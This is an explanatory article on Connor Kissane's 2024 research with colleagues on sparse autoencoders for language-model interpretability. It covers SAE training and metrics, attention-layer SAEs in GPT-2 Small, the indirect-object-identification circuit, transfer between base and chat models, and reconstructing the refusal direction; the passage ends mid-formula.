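# Connor Kissane on the usefulness and limits of sparse autoencoders

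## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what did Kissane set out to test?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activity of a larger network into parts a person can read. It is a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a trained network performs. Connor Kissane, an interpretability researcher, spent 2024 working with Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda to train SAEs on language models and test how useful the SAEs were. Their conclusions were mixed, and in March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority.

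### Why single neurons are hard to read

These models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next token. At each token position, the model keeps a vector of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Most layers have two parts: an attention layer, whose parallel "heads" move information between positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then works on each position separately. The attention layer's result is called the attention output. Researchers call the vector at any of these points an activation.

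A neuron, which is one entry in an activation, is often hard to interpret because the texts that make it large have nothing in common. The field calls this problem polysemanticity, meaning that one unit responds to several unrelated concepts. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) start from this problem in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* and note that attention heads have it too.

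The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, so each concept gets a direction that spans many neurons, and the directions overlap. The overlap is tolerable because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text. If this is right, the readable units are directions, and researchers have to find them without a list of concepts to start from.

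### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE searches for those directions by learning a large dictionary. Each entry is a latent (Kissane's earlier posts say "feature"), and it has a direction in activation space and a strength on each input. The encoder computes the strengths:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + c_i)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a vector of learned weights for latent $i$, and $c_i$ is a learned constant. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone, so a latent is either off or on with some positive strength. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

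$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

In this sum, $m$ is the number of latents, $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a learned vector that stays the same for every input. The rebuilt activation $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ never exactly matches the original $\mathbf{x}$. The error term, $\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$, is the part of the activation that the dictionary missed.

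Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small, on average over hundreds of millions of activations:

$$L(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert_2$ is the length of a direction and the researcher chooses $\lambda$ to set the penalty's weight. Multiplying by the length prevents training from lowering the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Tom Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published this recipe in April 2024 on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, and Kissane's later SAEs follow it closely. His SAEs for GPT-2 Small used an older Anthropic recipe in which every direction has length 1, so the penalty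 is $\lambda$ times the sum of the strengths.

In a toy example of what the penalty does, the activation is $\mathbf{x} = (2.0,\ 2.4,\ 1.1)$, the dictionary has four latents with invented meanings, and $\mathbf{b} = 0$.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder value before ReLU | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| French text | (1, 0, 0) | −0.1 | 0 |
| Computer code | (0, 1, 0) | −0.6 | 0 |
| Text about pets | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 3.0 | 3.0 |
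| Inside a question | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The rebuilt activation is 3.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 0, 1) = (1.8, 2.4, 1.0). It differs from the original by (0.2, 0, 0.1), a squared error of 0.05. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.1 × (3.0 + 1.0) = 0.4. Adding the squared error gives a loss of 0.45.

Setting the French latent to 2.0, code to 2.4 and question to 1.1 would rebuild the activation exactly, but these strengths add up to 5.5, so the loss would be 0.55. Training therefore pushes the autoencoder toward the slightly wrong account with two latents, "a question about pets", rather than the exact one with three. The first neuron in this example is also polysemantic, since it goes up for both French and pets.

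Real dictionaries are far bigger. Most of the GPT-2 Small SAEs have 24,576 latents for activations of 768 entries, and typically about 20 or fewer latents are on at once.

The loss has no term for whether a feature is meaningful. Researchers hope that a dictionary trained to be sparse will learn the directions the model uses, and Kissane's experiments test whether it does.

### How to tell whether an SAE is any good

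A few numbers come up again and again where Kissane evaluates an SAE. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input; in the toy case it is 2, and lower means sparser. Explained variance measures reconstruction against the crude strategy of always guessing the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}{\sum \lVert \mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}} \rVert_2^2}$$

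A dead latent is one that almost never activates. Kissane and colleagues count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate on any of 100,000 inputs, and they exclude dead latents when they report what share of a dictionary is interpretable. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, a February 2024 post by the same four researchers, 84% of the latents in the last layer were dead. The post reports that 66% of that layer's live latents were interpretable, which is only about a tenth of the whole dictionary.

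Whether a latent is "readable" is a human judgement. Two of the paper's authors looked at 30 randomly chosen live latents per SAE, studied the 20 texts that activated each one most strongly along with some weaker examples, and asked whether one clear explanation covered them. With only 30 latents per SAE, a score of 80% has a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%.

The remaining test looks at the model's behaviour. Researchers splice the SAE in: they replace the model's real activation with the SAE's reconstruction, let the later layers carry on from there, and see how much worse the model gets at predicting text. They measure this with cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. Loss recovered puts the damage on a scale:

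$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{\text{SAE}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}{CE_{\text{zero}} - CE_{\text{clean}}}$$

$CE_{\text{clean}}$ is the original model's loss, $CE_{\text{SAE}}$ is the loss with the SAE spliced in, and $CE_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when every entry of the activation is set to zero. The score is 100% for a perfect SAE and 0% for one that always outputs zeros.

Kissane's figures for Mistral-7B illustrate how loss recovered is calculated. A base model is trained only to predict text, and a chat model is the same model after further training to act as an assistant. On the chat version of Mistral-7B, with an SAE on the residual stream halfway up the model, the clean loss was 1.70. The loss was 1.78 with the SAE and 10.37 with the activation zeroed. The SAE therefore raised the loss by 0.08 and zeroing raised it by 8.67, so the loss recovered is 1 − 0.08/8.67, or about 99%.

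That score overstates the quality of the SAE because the baseline is so poor. Zeroing the residual stream halfway through Mistral-7B leaves the model doing no better than guessing blindly among its 32,000 tokens, which would give a loss of ln(32,000), or 10.37. Almost any reconstruction looks good next to that. An SAE that raised the loss by 0.43, over five times as much as this one did, would still score 95%. The Mistral SAE explained only 69% of the variance in the activations.

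Kissane and colleagues say of their own metric that zeroing may be too harsh a baseline, and that replacing an activation with its average, or with one from another input, may be more principled. They kept zeroing so that readers could compare their results with Anthropic's earlier ones. They also warn against comparing scores between different places in a model. Suppose that zeroing one attention layer's output raised the loss by only 0.4. An SAE that raised the loss by the same 0.08 would score 80% there, compared with 99% on the residual stream. They advise recording the raw losses as well.

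### The 2024 posts, and who did what

Kissane came to SAEs through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors. He was in the winter 2023–24 cohort, in the stream run by Nanda, and the first post came out of a two-week sprint during the training phase. Most of what followed carries the label "interim report". In order:

- **January.** *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* took the method Anthropic had used on MLPs and applied it to attention in a two-layer model. Kissane and Krzyzanowski contributed equally.
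- **3 February.** *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* extended this to all twelve layers of a real, if small, language model. Kissane trained the SAEs and identified the new families of latents.
- **6 March.** A post led by Krzyzanowski used the SAEs to describe all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. Krzyzanowski inspected the heads, and Kissane ran the closer study of two of them that seemed to do the same job.
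- **21 June.** A post on circuit analysis, meaning the tracing of how a model's parts combine to do a task, applied the SAEs to a well-known example. That case study was Kissane's; Krzyzanowski built a tool for tracing latents on any prompt.
- **June.** Kissane and colleagues gathered the work on attention into the paper already cited, which went to a workshop at ICML 2024, a machine learning conference. Joseph Bloom joined as an author and trained the SAE for the largest model, Gemma-2B.
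- **Summer.** A post tested whether an SAE trained on a base model also works on the chat model, and the reverse. Kissane did all the experiments and the writing, while Krzyzanowski trained the SAEs for one of the three model pairs.
- **29 September.** *Base LLMs refuse too* showed that base models already turn down many harmful requests. Kissane ran every experiment and wrote it. It uses no SAEs, but it set up the November study.
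- **Late October.** *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* reproduced a result that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, had published days earlier. A crosscoder is a variant of the SAE, here trained on two models at once to see which latents they share. Kissane trained it and wrote the post.
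- **7 November.** *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* asked whether SAEs could rebuild the refusal direction, the difference between a chat model's average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions. Kissane trained the SAEs, designed the tests, ran them and wrote the post.

The contribution statements show that most of the starting ideas came from other people. Nanda suggested the original project on attention, the test of transfer between base and chat models, and the release of an open crosscoder. For the November study, Conmy proposed looking at the refusal direction through SAEs, Krzyzanowski first noticed that one SAE needed a great many latents to express it, and Nanda suggested training a new SAE on chat data. Kissane mostly contributed the experiments and, from the summer on, the text as well. He signed and often drafted the opinions in the posts, but he held them jointly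 with three other people.

### The question he put to SAEs

By mid-2024 hardly anyone in the field doubted that SAEs learn latents with recognisable meanings, but it was less clear how useful SAEs were. In the June post on circuit analysis, Kissane and his co-authors wrote of "a concerning lack of evidence that SAEs are useful interpretability tools in practice". They also worried that a readable latent might not be a variable the model actually computes with.

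The second worry is easier to test experimentally. A researcher can remove one latent's contribution, $f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$, from the activation, keep everything else including the error term, and see whether the output changes as the latent's label predicts. Better still, the researcher can use the latents to form a hypothesis and then check it with methods that don't involve an SAE, which guards against mistaking a quirk of the dictionary for a fact about the model.

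*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, a later paper, supports that caution. It compared SAEs that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For one layer of Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents were shared across different starts. If the model had one true list of variables and SAEs reliably found it, the overlap should be much higher. SAEs of the type Kissane trained were more stable than a newer type, so the overlap may be higher than 30% for his own dictionaries.

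Usefulness is harder to assess, because it depends on the task and the alternatives. Standard metrics are not enough to judge it, since an SAE's loss tracks its usefulness only imperfectly, according to the same April 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane and his co-authors chose refusal as their test because it matters for safety, and contrasted it with toy tasks that researchers pick because they are easy to interpret. Refusal also came with a known answer, because researchers can compute the refusal direction from a few dozen pairs of instructions without training an SAE.

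Much of the later argument over SAEs is about simpler alternatives of this kind. The main one is the linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one chosen concept. It learns a direction $\mathbf{v}$ and a threshold $t$, and classifies the concept as present when $\mathbf{v} \cdot \mathbf{x} > t$. Somebody has to name the concept and collect examples of it before training a probe. An SAE requires neither step, so it has a clear advantage when nobody knows what to look for, but the case for using one is much weaker when the concept is already known.

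## Did SAEs help him explain how a model works?

Kissane spent the first half of 2024 on attention layers, and the first results were encouraging. In January he and his co-authors reported on an SAE for the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer transformer that Nanda had released for interpretability research. The SAE had an L0 of about 12 and recovered 87% of the loss. Of 50 randomly chosen latents, 76% were live, and the researchers judged 82% of the live ones readable.

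A month later they had SAEs for all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports loss recovered of 76% to 99% and an L0 of 3 to 21, depending on the layer. Between 64% and 100% of the live latents they inspected were readable. The share of dead latents ranged from 5% in layer 4 to 84% in the last layer. The four researchers were optimistic about larger models, partly because they had barely changed their training recipe.

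SAEs trained on attention outputs may be especially prone to dead latents. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B vary along fewer independent directions than the residual stream does. In one set of SAEs for layer 7, 85% to 94% of the attention latents were dead, depending on dictionary size, compared with 2% to 17% for the residual stream. This is a correlation in a different model, so it is only a possible reason for the 84%.

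In the January post, the researchers also warned that capturing every feature might take a much larger dictionary. One latent was active when "board" was the next word by induction, the rule that if "black" was followed by "board" earlier in the text and "black" comes up again, "board" is predicted to follow. They found 586 latents that each seemed to do this for a different next token. An automatic check of their behaviour confirmed 450, compared with 3 of 500 in a control group. But the model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and the dictionary had only 16,384 entries. If the model has one induction feature per token, this family alone would need a dictionary about three times as wide. They wrote that if there are many such families, extracting every feature might be "extremely expensive".

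### Tracing a latent to heads and words

At each position, an attention head gives a weight to every token so far. These weights are its attention pattern. The head then outputs a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one from each token. In GPT-2 Small, each of a layer's 12 heads outputs 64 numbers. Kissane trained his SAEs on the 12 outputs laid end to end, before the layer mixes them, so every block of 64 numbers belongs to a known head. That makes it possible to split up a latent's strength (leaving out the constant):

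$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{z} = \sum_{j} \mathbf{w}_{i,j} \cdot \mathbf{z}_j = \sum_{j}\sum_{s} A_{j,s}\,(\mathbf{w}_{i,j} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{j,s})$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_j$ is the output of head $j$, and $\mathbf{w}_{i,j}$ is the block of latent $i$'s encoder weights that multiplies it. $\mathbf{v}_{j,s}$ is head $j$'s value vector for token $s$, and $A_{j,s}$ is the head's attention weight on that token. Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one head and one token. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution, or DFA. The decomposition still holds after the ReLU, which leaves the strength of an active latent unchanged.

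A single head accounted for 94% of the variance in the "board" latent's strength, and most of the contribution came from earlier "board" tokens. Three heads contributed substantially to a latent for questions starting with "Which", so anyone studying those heads one at a time could easily have missed it.

Krzyzanowski built a tool, Recursive DFA, that applies the idea repeatedly. It picks an important source token, uses another SAE to split the residual stream there into latents, and works out which earlier layers produced each one. If it finds an earlier attention latent, it repeats the process from there. On the prompt "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't", the tool traced a latent that predicts "he" and "his" back to the word "is", and from there to a layer-2 latent active just after "Dave". The trace was incomplete. At one step the SAE's error term was larger than any latent, and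 at the next the biggest contribution came from an MLP, which the method can't trace through because an MLP is not linear. The method also holds attention patterns fixed, so it can show what a head moved but not why the head attended to that token.

### What the heads do

To survey all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, Krzyzanowski used a measure that takes less compute, the share of a latent's decoder direction that lies in each head's block. He then read the ten latents with the largest share for each head. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks. This criterion is strict, since another 8 heads had only one or two latents that didn't fit.

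Kissane checked one case without an SAE. The latents for head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero) suggested that it both copies digits and helps complete web addresses. Removing it hurt the model on both tasks more than removing any other head in that layer. Studying a head only on a narrow dataset can be misleading, because the head can behave quite differently on broad text, according to a 2026 article on the Transformer Circuits Thread about a tool for inspecting heads in Claude Haiku 3.5.

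Kissane also looked into why models have so many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5. The top latents for head 5.1 were active mostly where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, while those for head 5.5 needed only one. He tested this on random repeated tokens by measuring the average attention each head paid to the token that induction would pick. Head 5.1's attention rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7 once the match was at least two tokens long, while head 5.5's was already 0.7 with a single token. He then edited real passages with long matches so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's stayed at 0.43. This is good evidence that the two heads have different jobs, and it doesn't depend on the SAE being right, because the SAE only supplied the idea.

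### The test on a known circuit

The most demanding test was a task that other researchers had already studied by hand. In indirect object identification (IOI), a sentence names two people and then repeats one of them, and the model has to supply the other name. For example, a clause about John and Mary going to the store leads into "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the right next word is "Mary". Kevin Wang, Conmy and colleagues had described in 2022 how GPT-2 Small does this:

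1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect, at the second "John", that the name is a repeat.
2. "S-inhibition" heads carry this information to the end of the sentence. (S is the subject, John.)
3. "Name mover" heads at the end then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" into the prediction.

This route carries the identity of the repeated name and a "positional signal" that points to where the name first appeared. Wang's group had not worked out what that signal consisted of. It could have been the name's absolute position in the text or its distance from the second mention.

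Kissane and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". They took the layer-5 attention output at the second "John", split it into latents plus the error term, and removed the latents one at a time. Hundreds of latents were active there at least once over 100 prompts, but only three lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. Removing the error term had little effect.

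All three latents were active on repeated words and depended on the word "and". Two mattered when the repeated name had first appeared before "and", as in "John and Mary … John", and the third when it had first appeared after, as in "Mary and John … John". This suggested that the positional signal encodes which side of "and" the name was on. The attention patterns alone could hardly have revealed this, because all three latents came mainly from head 5.5, which appears to do ordinary induction in both cases.

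To check the idea without SAEs, Kissane replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from a different prompt. The new prompt had other names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where zeroing these outputs counts as 0%. That rules out absolute position and distance as explanations, but the model could still be tracking whether the name came first or second. He then ran another test in which the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", and the model kept only 43%.

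The second result is strong evidence that "and" matters, but weaker evidence for the researchers' hypothesis that the signal depends "solely" on the name's position relative to "and". With other replacements, the model kept between 29% (for "including") and 68% (for "plus"). Words that work like "and" may produce part of the same signal, or the model may also use the order of the names.

Kissane next examined how the signal affects the name mover heads. A head's attention to a token depends on an attention score, which comes from multiplying a "query" vector at the current position with a "key" vector at the other token. Both are close to linear functions of earlier activations. If an SAE splits each side into latents, the score becomes a sum over pairs:

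$$\text{score} \approx \sum_{i}\sum_{k} f_i\, g_k\, (\mathbf{d}_i^{\top} M\, \mathbf{e}_k)$$

The $f_i$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the strengths and directions of the layer-5 attention latents, and $g_k$ and $\mathbf{e}_k$ are those of residual stream latents at the other token. The matrix $M$ combines the model's weights along one route, here through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover head 9.9. Over 100 prompts, eight pairs of latents explained 62% of the variance in scores for attention to the second name in the sentence, and all the terms that involved an SAE error explained about 15%.

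The pairs lowered attention to the second name when it was John, as the term "S-inhibition" implies, but they also raised attention to it when it was Mary, which was a new finding. So head 8.6 partly boosts the right answer instead of only suppressing the wrong one. This account covers just one route through the circuit, but it is more specific than the one from studying whole heads.

### Where the SAEs failed

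All of this relied on layers where the SAE kept the information needed for the task. Kissane tested each layer by splicing in its SAE and running the task.

| Layers | Loss recovered on ordinary text | Effect on the IOI task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | Clear drop in logit difference |
| 1–6 | 78–90% | Logit difference about unchanged |
| 7–8 | 76–83% | Clear drop in logit difference |
| 9–11 | 83–89% | Logit difference rises, but predictions are distorted |

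The rise in the last three layers was not an improvement, because a second measure showed that the SAEs had changed the model's output a lot. This measure, KL divergence, compares all of the model's predicted probabilities before and after. The known circuit has its S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and its name movers in layers 9 to 11. The SAEs were therefore unusable for the second half of the circuit, and Kissane could not trace it from end to end.

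The general metrics did not predict which SAEs would damage the model's performance on the task. The layer 0 SAE had the highest loss recovered but still damaged performance, while the layer 1 SAE recovered only 78% and preserved it.

Kissane and colleagues offer a hypothesis about the late layers, though it doesn't explain layer 0. Middle layers may use general features such as "this is a repeated word", while late layers may need specific ones such as "the name Mary comes next". The specific features would be far more numerous and each would be rare in the training text, so an SAE would have trouble learning them. This is the same worry as the January one about needing one latent per word, and Kissane later found a similar gap with refusal.

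In their June post, the researchers called SAEs a valuable tool that had given them new insights into a well-studied circuit, but also "unreliable and far from a silver bullet". They described their SAEs as "pretty useless" for the later layers and said they did not know whether bigger and better ones would fix this. They remained "tentatively optimistic". They advised starting any circuit analysis by checking whether the SAE destroys key information. Given the figures for layer 0, that means checking on the task itself with more than one measure.

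### Against a dictionary made with labels

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set SAEs a harder standard on the same task and the same model. They made a supervised dictionary, using what was already known about the circuit. Its direction for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation on prompts where that is true, minus the average on all prompts:

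$$\mathbf{u}_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a} \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{a}]$$

They did the same for each repeated name and for the order of the names. They could rebuild a sentence's activations well enough for the model to do the task by adding the three matching directions to the overall average. Swapping one direction for another changed, for example, which name the model treated as the indirect object. They then tried to do the same with SAE latents.

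In 2024 they concluded that SAEs fell short of the supervised dictionary, whether trained on general web text or only on sentences from the task. The version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) published at the ICLR conference under the same title is more favorable to SAEs. Two newer designs, gated and top-K SAEs, came close to the supervised dictionary when the researchers edited activations by swapping as few as two latents. But they trained those SAEs on sentences from the task. Standard SAEs trained on general text, the kind Kissane used, did poorly at both rebuilding and editing the activations.

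That supports his caution and suggests that the choice of training data was part of the problem. It is less favourable than his own results for layers 1 to 6, but the tests differ, because Makelov's group worked with the activations of individual heads rather than whole layers. The two projects are also not fully independent, because Nanda supervised both and Kissane took his splicing test on this task partly from Makelov's work.

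Makelov and colleagues also found that latents can be missing for a reason other than rarity. The query of head 10.0 contains both the indirect object and the repeated name. The best SAE from a wide range of training settings had a reasonably accurate latent for 85% of the names as indirect objects, but for at most 10% as repeated subjects. Every sentence contains one of each, so neither is rare. The directions for the indirect object were slightly longer, and when the researchers weakened them, more latents for the repeated name appeared. An SAE can therefore miss a common concept because a somewhat stronger one shares the activation. Kissane's hypothesis may be right about the late layers, but bigger dictionaries and more text might not be enough to fix them.

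The supervised dictionary also has a weakness, since somebody has to choose the labels. All the sentences in Makelov's dataset join the two names with "and", so the first name is always the one before "and". A direction computed from the label "first or second" would look the same whether the model was using the order of the names or their position relative to "and". Kissane's latents pointed to "and" even though nobody had thought to label it.

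### Anthropic's work on attention

In 2025 Anthropic's interpretability team tried attention-output SAEs in its method for tracing computation, which graphs how features influence one another. In *Progress on Attention*, which they present as preliminary, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues confirm that the latents are broadly readable and include induction and succession (as in "15, 16" leading to "17"). They found the latents "moderately useful" for making the graphs easier to interpret, but less so than they had expected. Many resembled features already in the graphs or were easy to guess from those features.

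They generally preferred multi-token transcoders. These are trained to predict an attention layer's output from its input across the whole text. Each feature is tied to a fixed mix of heads, so a researcher can see where information comes from and where it goes. When the team restricted each feature to one head, they usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This supports Kissane's decision to train on all of a layer's heads together.

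Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) ran into the reconstruction problem at a larger scale in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. They considered attention-output SAEs and multi-token transcoders for their graphs, but with either one, errors built up across layers until error terms dominated the results. They used residual-stream SAEs instead.

With those SAEs, they split attention scores in Claude 3.5 Haiku into contributions from pairs of latents, the same kind of calculation Kissane used to analyze head 9.9. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the important heads attended to the right option because of a "correct answer" feature on its tokens. The researchers tested this by suppressing the feature there, adding it to a wrong option, and checking how the model's answer changed. Their method explains only the scores. A head's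 final attention pattern also depends on how the scores at different tokens compete, and researchers still have to find the important cases of this by manual inspection.

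## Can an SAE be trained once and reused on other models and data?

Training SAEs is expensive. Kissane trained each of his Mistral-7B SAEs on 800 million tokens, and each covered only one layer. Developers also keep fine-tuning their models, or training them further, and training new SAEs for every version could cost too much. In July 2024, Kissane and his three co-authors therefore tested whether an SAE trained on a base model still works after the model is fine-tuned for chat. They saw this as a test of whether SAEs could be a general-purpose tool.

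### Swapping SAEs between base and chat models

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle-layer residual stream of each model in three pairs of base and chat models. They trained all six SAEs on the Pile, a large public dataset of web text. They then spliced each SAE into its own model and into the other model of the pair.

| Model | Loss added by its own SAE | Loss added by the other SAE | Variance explained by its own SAE | Variance explained by the other SAE |
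|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B base | 0.12 | 0.28 | 68% | 53% |
| Mistral-7B chat | 0.08 | 0.10 | 69% | 61% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B base | 0.36 | 0.38 | 74% | 70% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B chat | 0.43 | 0.24 | 76% | 59% |
| Gemma v1 2B base | 0.45 | 96.19 | 78% | below 0 |
| Gemma v1 2B chat | 0.06 | 6.99 | 79% | below 0 |

On the chat version of Mistral-7B, the base SAE added 0.10 to the loss and the chat model's own SAE added 0.08. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. On the base model, the chat SAE added 0.28 and the base model's own SAE added 0.12. This asymmetry is useful because most published SAEs come from base models. But the loss overstates how well the base SAE transferred. It explained less of the chat model's variance than the chat SAE did, and it used more latents (an L0 of 126 against 101).

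On the Qwen chat model, the base SAE did better than the model's own SAE on loss but much worse on explained variance, which is puzzling. With only one SAE per model, we can't tell how much of this is due to chance.

SAEs clearly failed to transfer between the base and fine-tuned versions of Gemma v1 2B. Kissane and his co-authors attribute this to fine-tuning having changed its weights far more than those of the other models they examined. So an SAE can still work after ordinary fine-tuning, but anyone reusing one needs to check how much the model's weights have changed.

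All these figures exclude activations with an extreme norm (the length of the vector). These were less than 1% of activations in every model and mostly occurred at the token that starts a text or at newlines. The SAEs reconstructed them very badly when they came from a model the SAE wasn't trained on. Including them lowered the variance that the base SAE explained on Mistral's chat model from 61% to 32%, and raised the added loss from 0.10 to 0.14.

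Other groups leave out similar activations. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the public collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, and Qwen Scope filters out activations with large norms.

Kissane also repaired the Mistral base SAE with a little more training, on 5 million tokens of the Pile run through the chat model. With the extreme activations included, the repaired SAE added 0.11 to the loss and explained 65% of the variance. The SAE he had trained from scratch on 160 times as much text added 0.08 and explained 69%. He did not check whether the repaired latents were as readable, and the shorter training would be no use if they were unreadable.

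In a smaller test, the two SAEs again performed similarly, but both did worse on chat answers than on web text. The researchers had Mistral's chat model answer about 50 instructions, then spliced each SAE into the model as it processed those answers. The loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat SAE and to 0.49 with the base SAE. Kissane and his co-authors wrote that they might need to train SAEs on chat-style text.

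### Two SAEs and a known target

They tested that idea in November. Kissane trained two SAEs on the middle layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million training tokens. The SAEs differed only in their training data. One was trained on the Pile, and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a dataset of a million conversations with various chatbots. He put both datasets into Qwen's chat format, so each passage from the Pile looked like a user's message.

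The two SAEs differed modestly on the usual metrics. On chat text, the chat-log SAE explained 81% of the variance and the web-text SAE explained 75%. On the Pile, the web-text SAE did better by a similar margin.

The refusal direction gave a sharper test. Kissane computed this direction, $\mathbf{r}$, from 64 pairs of instructions, using the activation at the last token before the model answers. Running the same activations through an SAE and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives the SAE's version of the direction. The constant $\mathbf{b}$ cancels, which leaves a sum over latents:

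$$\hat{\mathbf{r}} = \sum_{i} \left(\bar{f}_{i,\text{harmful}} - \bar{f}_{i,\text{harmless}}\right)\mathbf{d}_i$$

Each coefficient is the difference between a latent's average strength on harmful and on harmless instructions. If the SAE has a latent for the concept behind refusal, a few terms should rebuild $\mathbf{r}$. Kissane kept the $k$ latents with the largest coefficients, refitted those coefficients to match $\mathbf{r}$ as closely as possible, and measured the remaining error for different values of $k$. The web-text SAE needed more than 32 latents to reach a lower error than the chat-log SAE did with one.

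He then read the texts that most strongly activated the top three latents of each SAE. The "chat markers" in the table are the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

| SAE | Coefficient | Where the latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | 1.55 | Chat markers after a harmful request |
| Chat logs | 0.92 | Chat markers after a harmful request, often a sexual one |
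| Chat logs | −0.79 | Chat markers after a harmless instruction |
| Web text | 1.18 | Chat markers, often after the assistant's answer |
| Web text | 0.99 | Newlines and some chat markers, often in text about chemistry |
| Web text | −0.84 | Chat markers after a harmless instruction |

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* acknowledges that its labels come from a quick reading. Going by these labels, the three chat-log latents together explain the refusal direction, while two of the three web-text latents have no obvious connection with refusal.

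The web-text SAE had a latent related to harm, but it was active on words such as "bomb" in any context, so it tracked mentions of harm more than harmful requests. The best latent from the chat-log SAE was closer to the refusal direction and had more influence on whether the model refused.

### Did the model or the data matter more?

The two posts' results seem to conflict, since SAEs transferred well in July but failed on a new kind of text in November. To separate the effects of model and data, Kissane trained two more SAEs on the base version of Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on each dataset, which gave him all four combinations. He used the chat model's refusal direction as the target for all four.

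The SAE trained on the base model with chat logs reconstructed the direction more faithfully than the one trained on the chat model with web text, and it had a latent closer to the direction. For this concept, using chat data mattered more than training the SAE on the chat model.

The July result fits with this. All the SAEs in that study were trained on the Pile, and the main tests also used the Pile, so only the model changed. But the November comparison covers only one concept in one pair of models. When two versions of a model differ as much as those of Gemma v1 2B, the version could easily matter more than the data.

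Kissane's September post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, helps explain how an SAE trained on a base model could find a direction for refusal. Base models from three families refused 48% of 100 harmful requests on average, compared with 90% for their chat versions. Both kinds refused 3% of harmless requests. Qwen 1.5 0.5B was among the models tested, so its base version probably already represents something like refusal.

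The exact rates deserve little weight because small changes to a prompt can alter a base model's answers a lot, and the training data of newer base models may include text written by chatbots. In that post, Kissane and his co-authors hoped that tools like SAEs would make the circuits behind refusal easier to study. Less than six weeks later, they called the web-text SAE's result on refusal "disappointing".

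### Rare concepts

They attributed this to how rare harmful requests are in the Pile, which has plenty of text about harmful things but few instructions that ask for them. An SAE with about 32,000 latents gains little by using one for something so uncommon. They cited an earlier Anthropic finding that a concept's chance of getting its own latent depends on how often it appears in the training text, and that rarer concepts need larger dictionaries. They had offered a similar explanation for the missing latents in GPT-2 Small's later attention layers.

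A more recent study helps to make the argument precise. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, note that if a feature occurs with probability $p$ and samples are independent, it is missing from $U$ samples with probability

$$(1-p)^U$$

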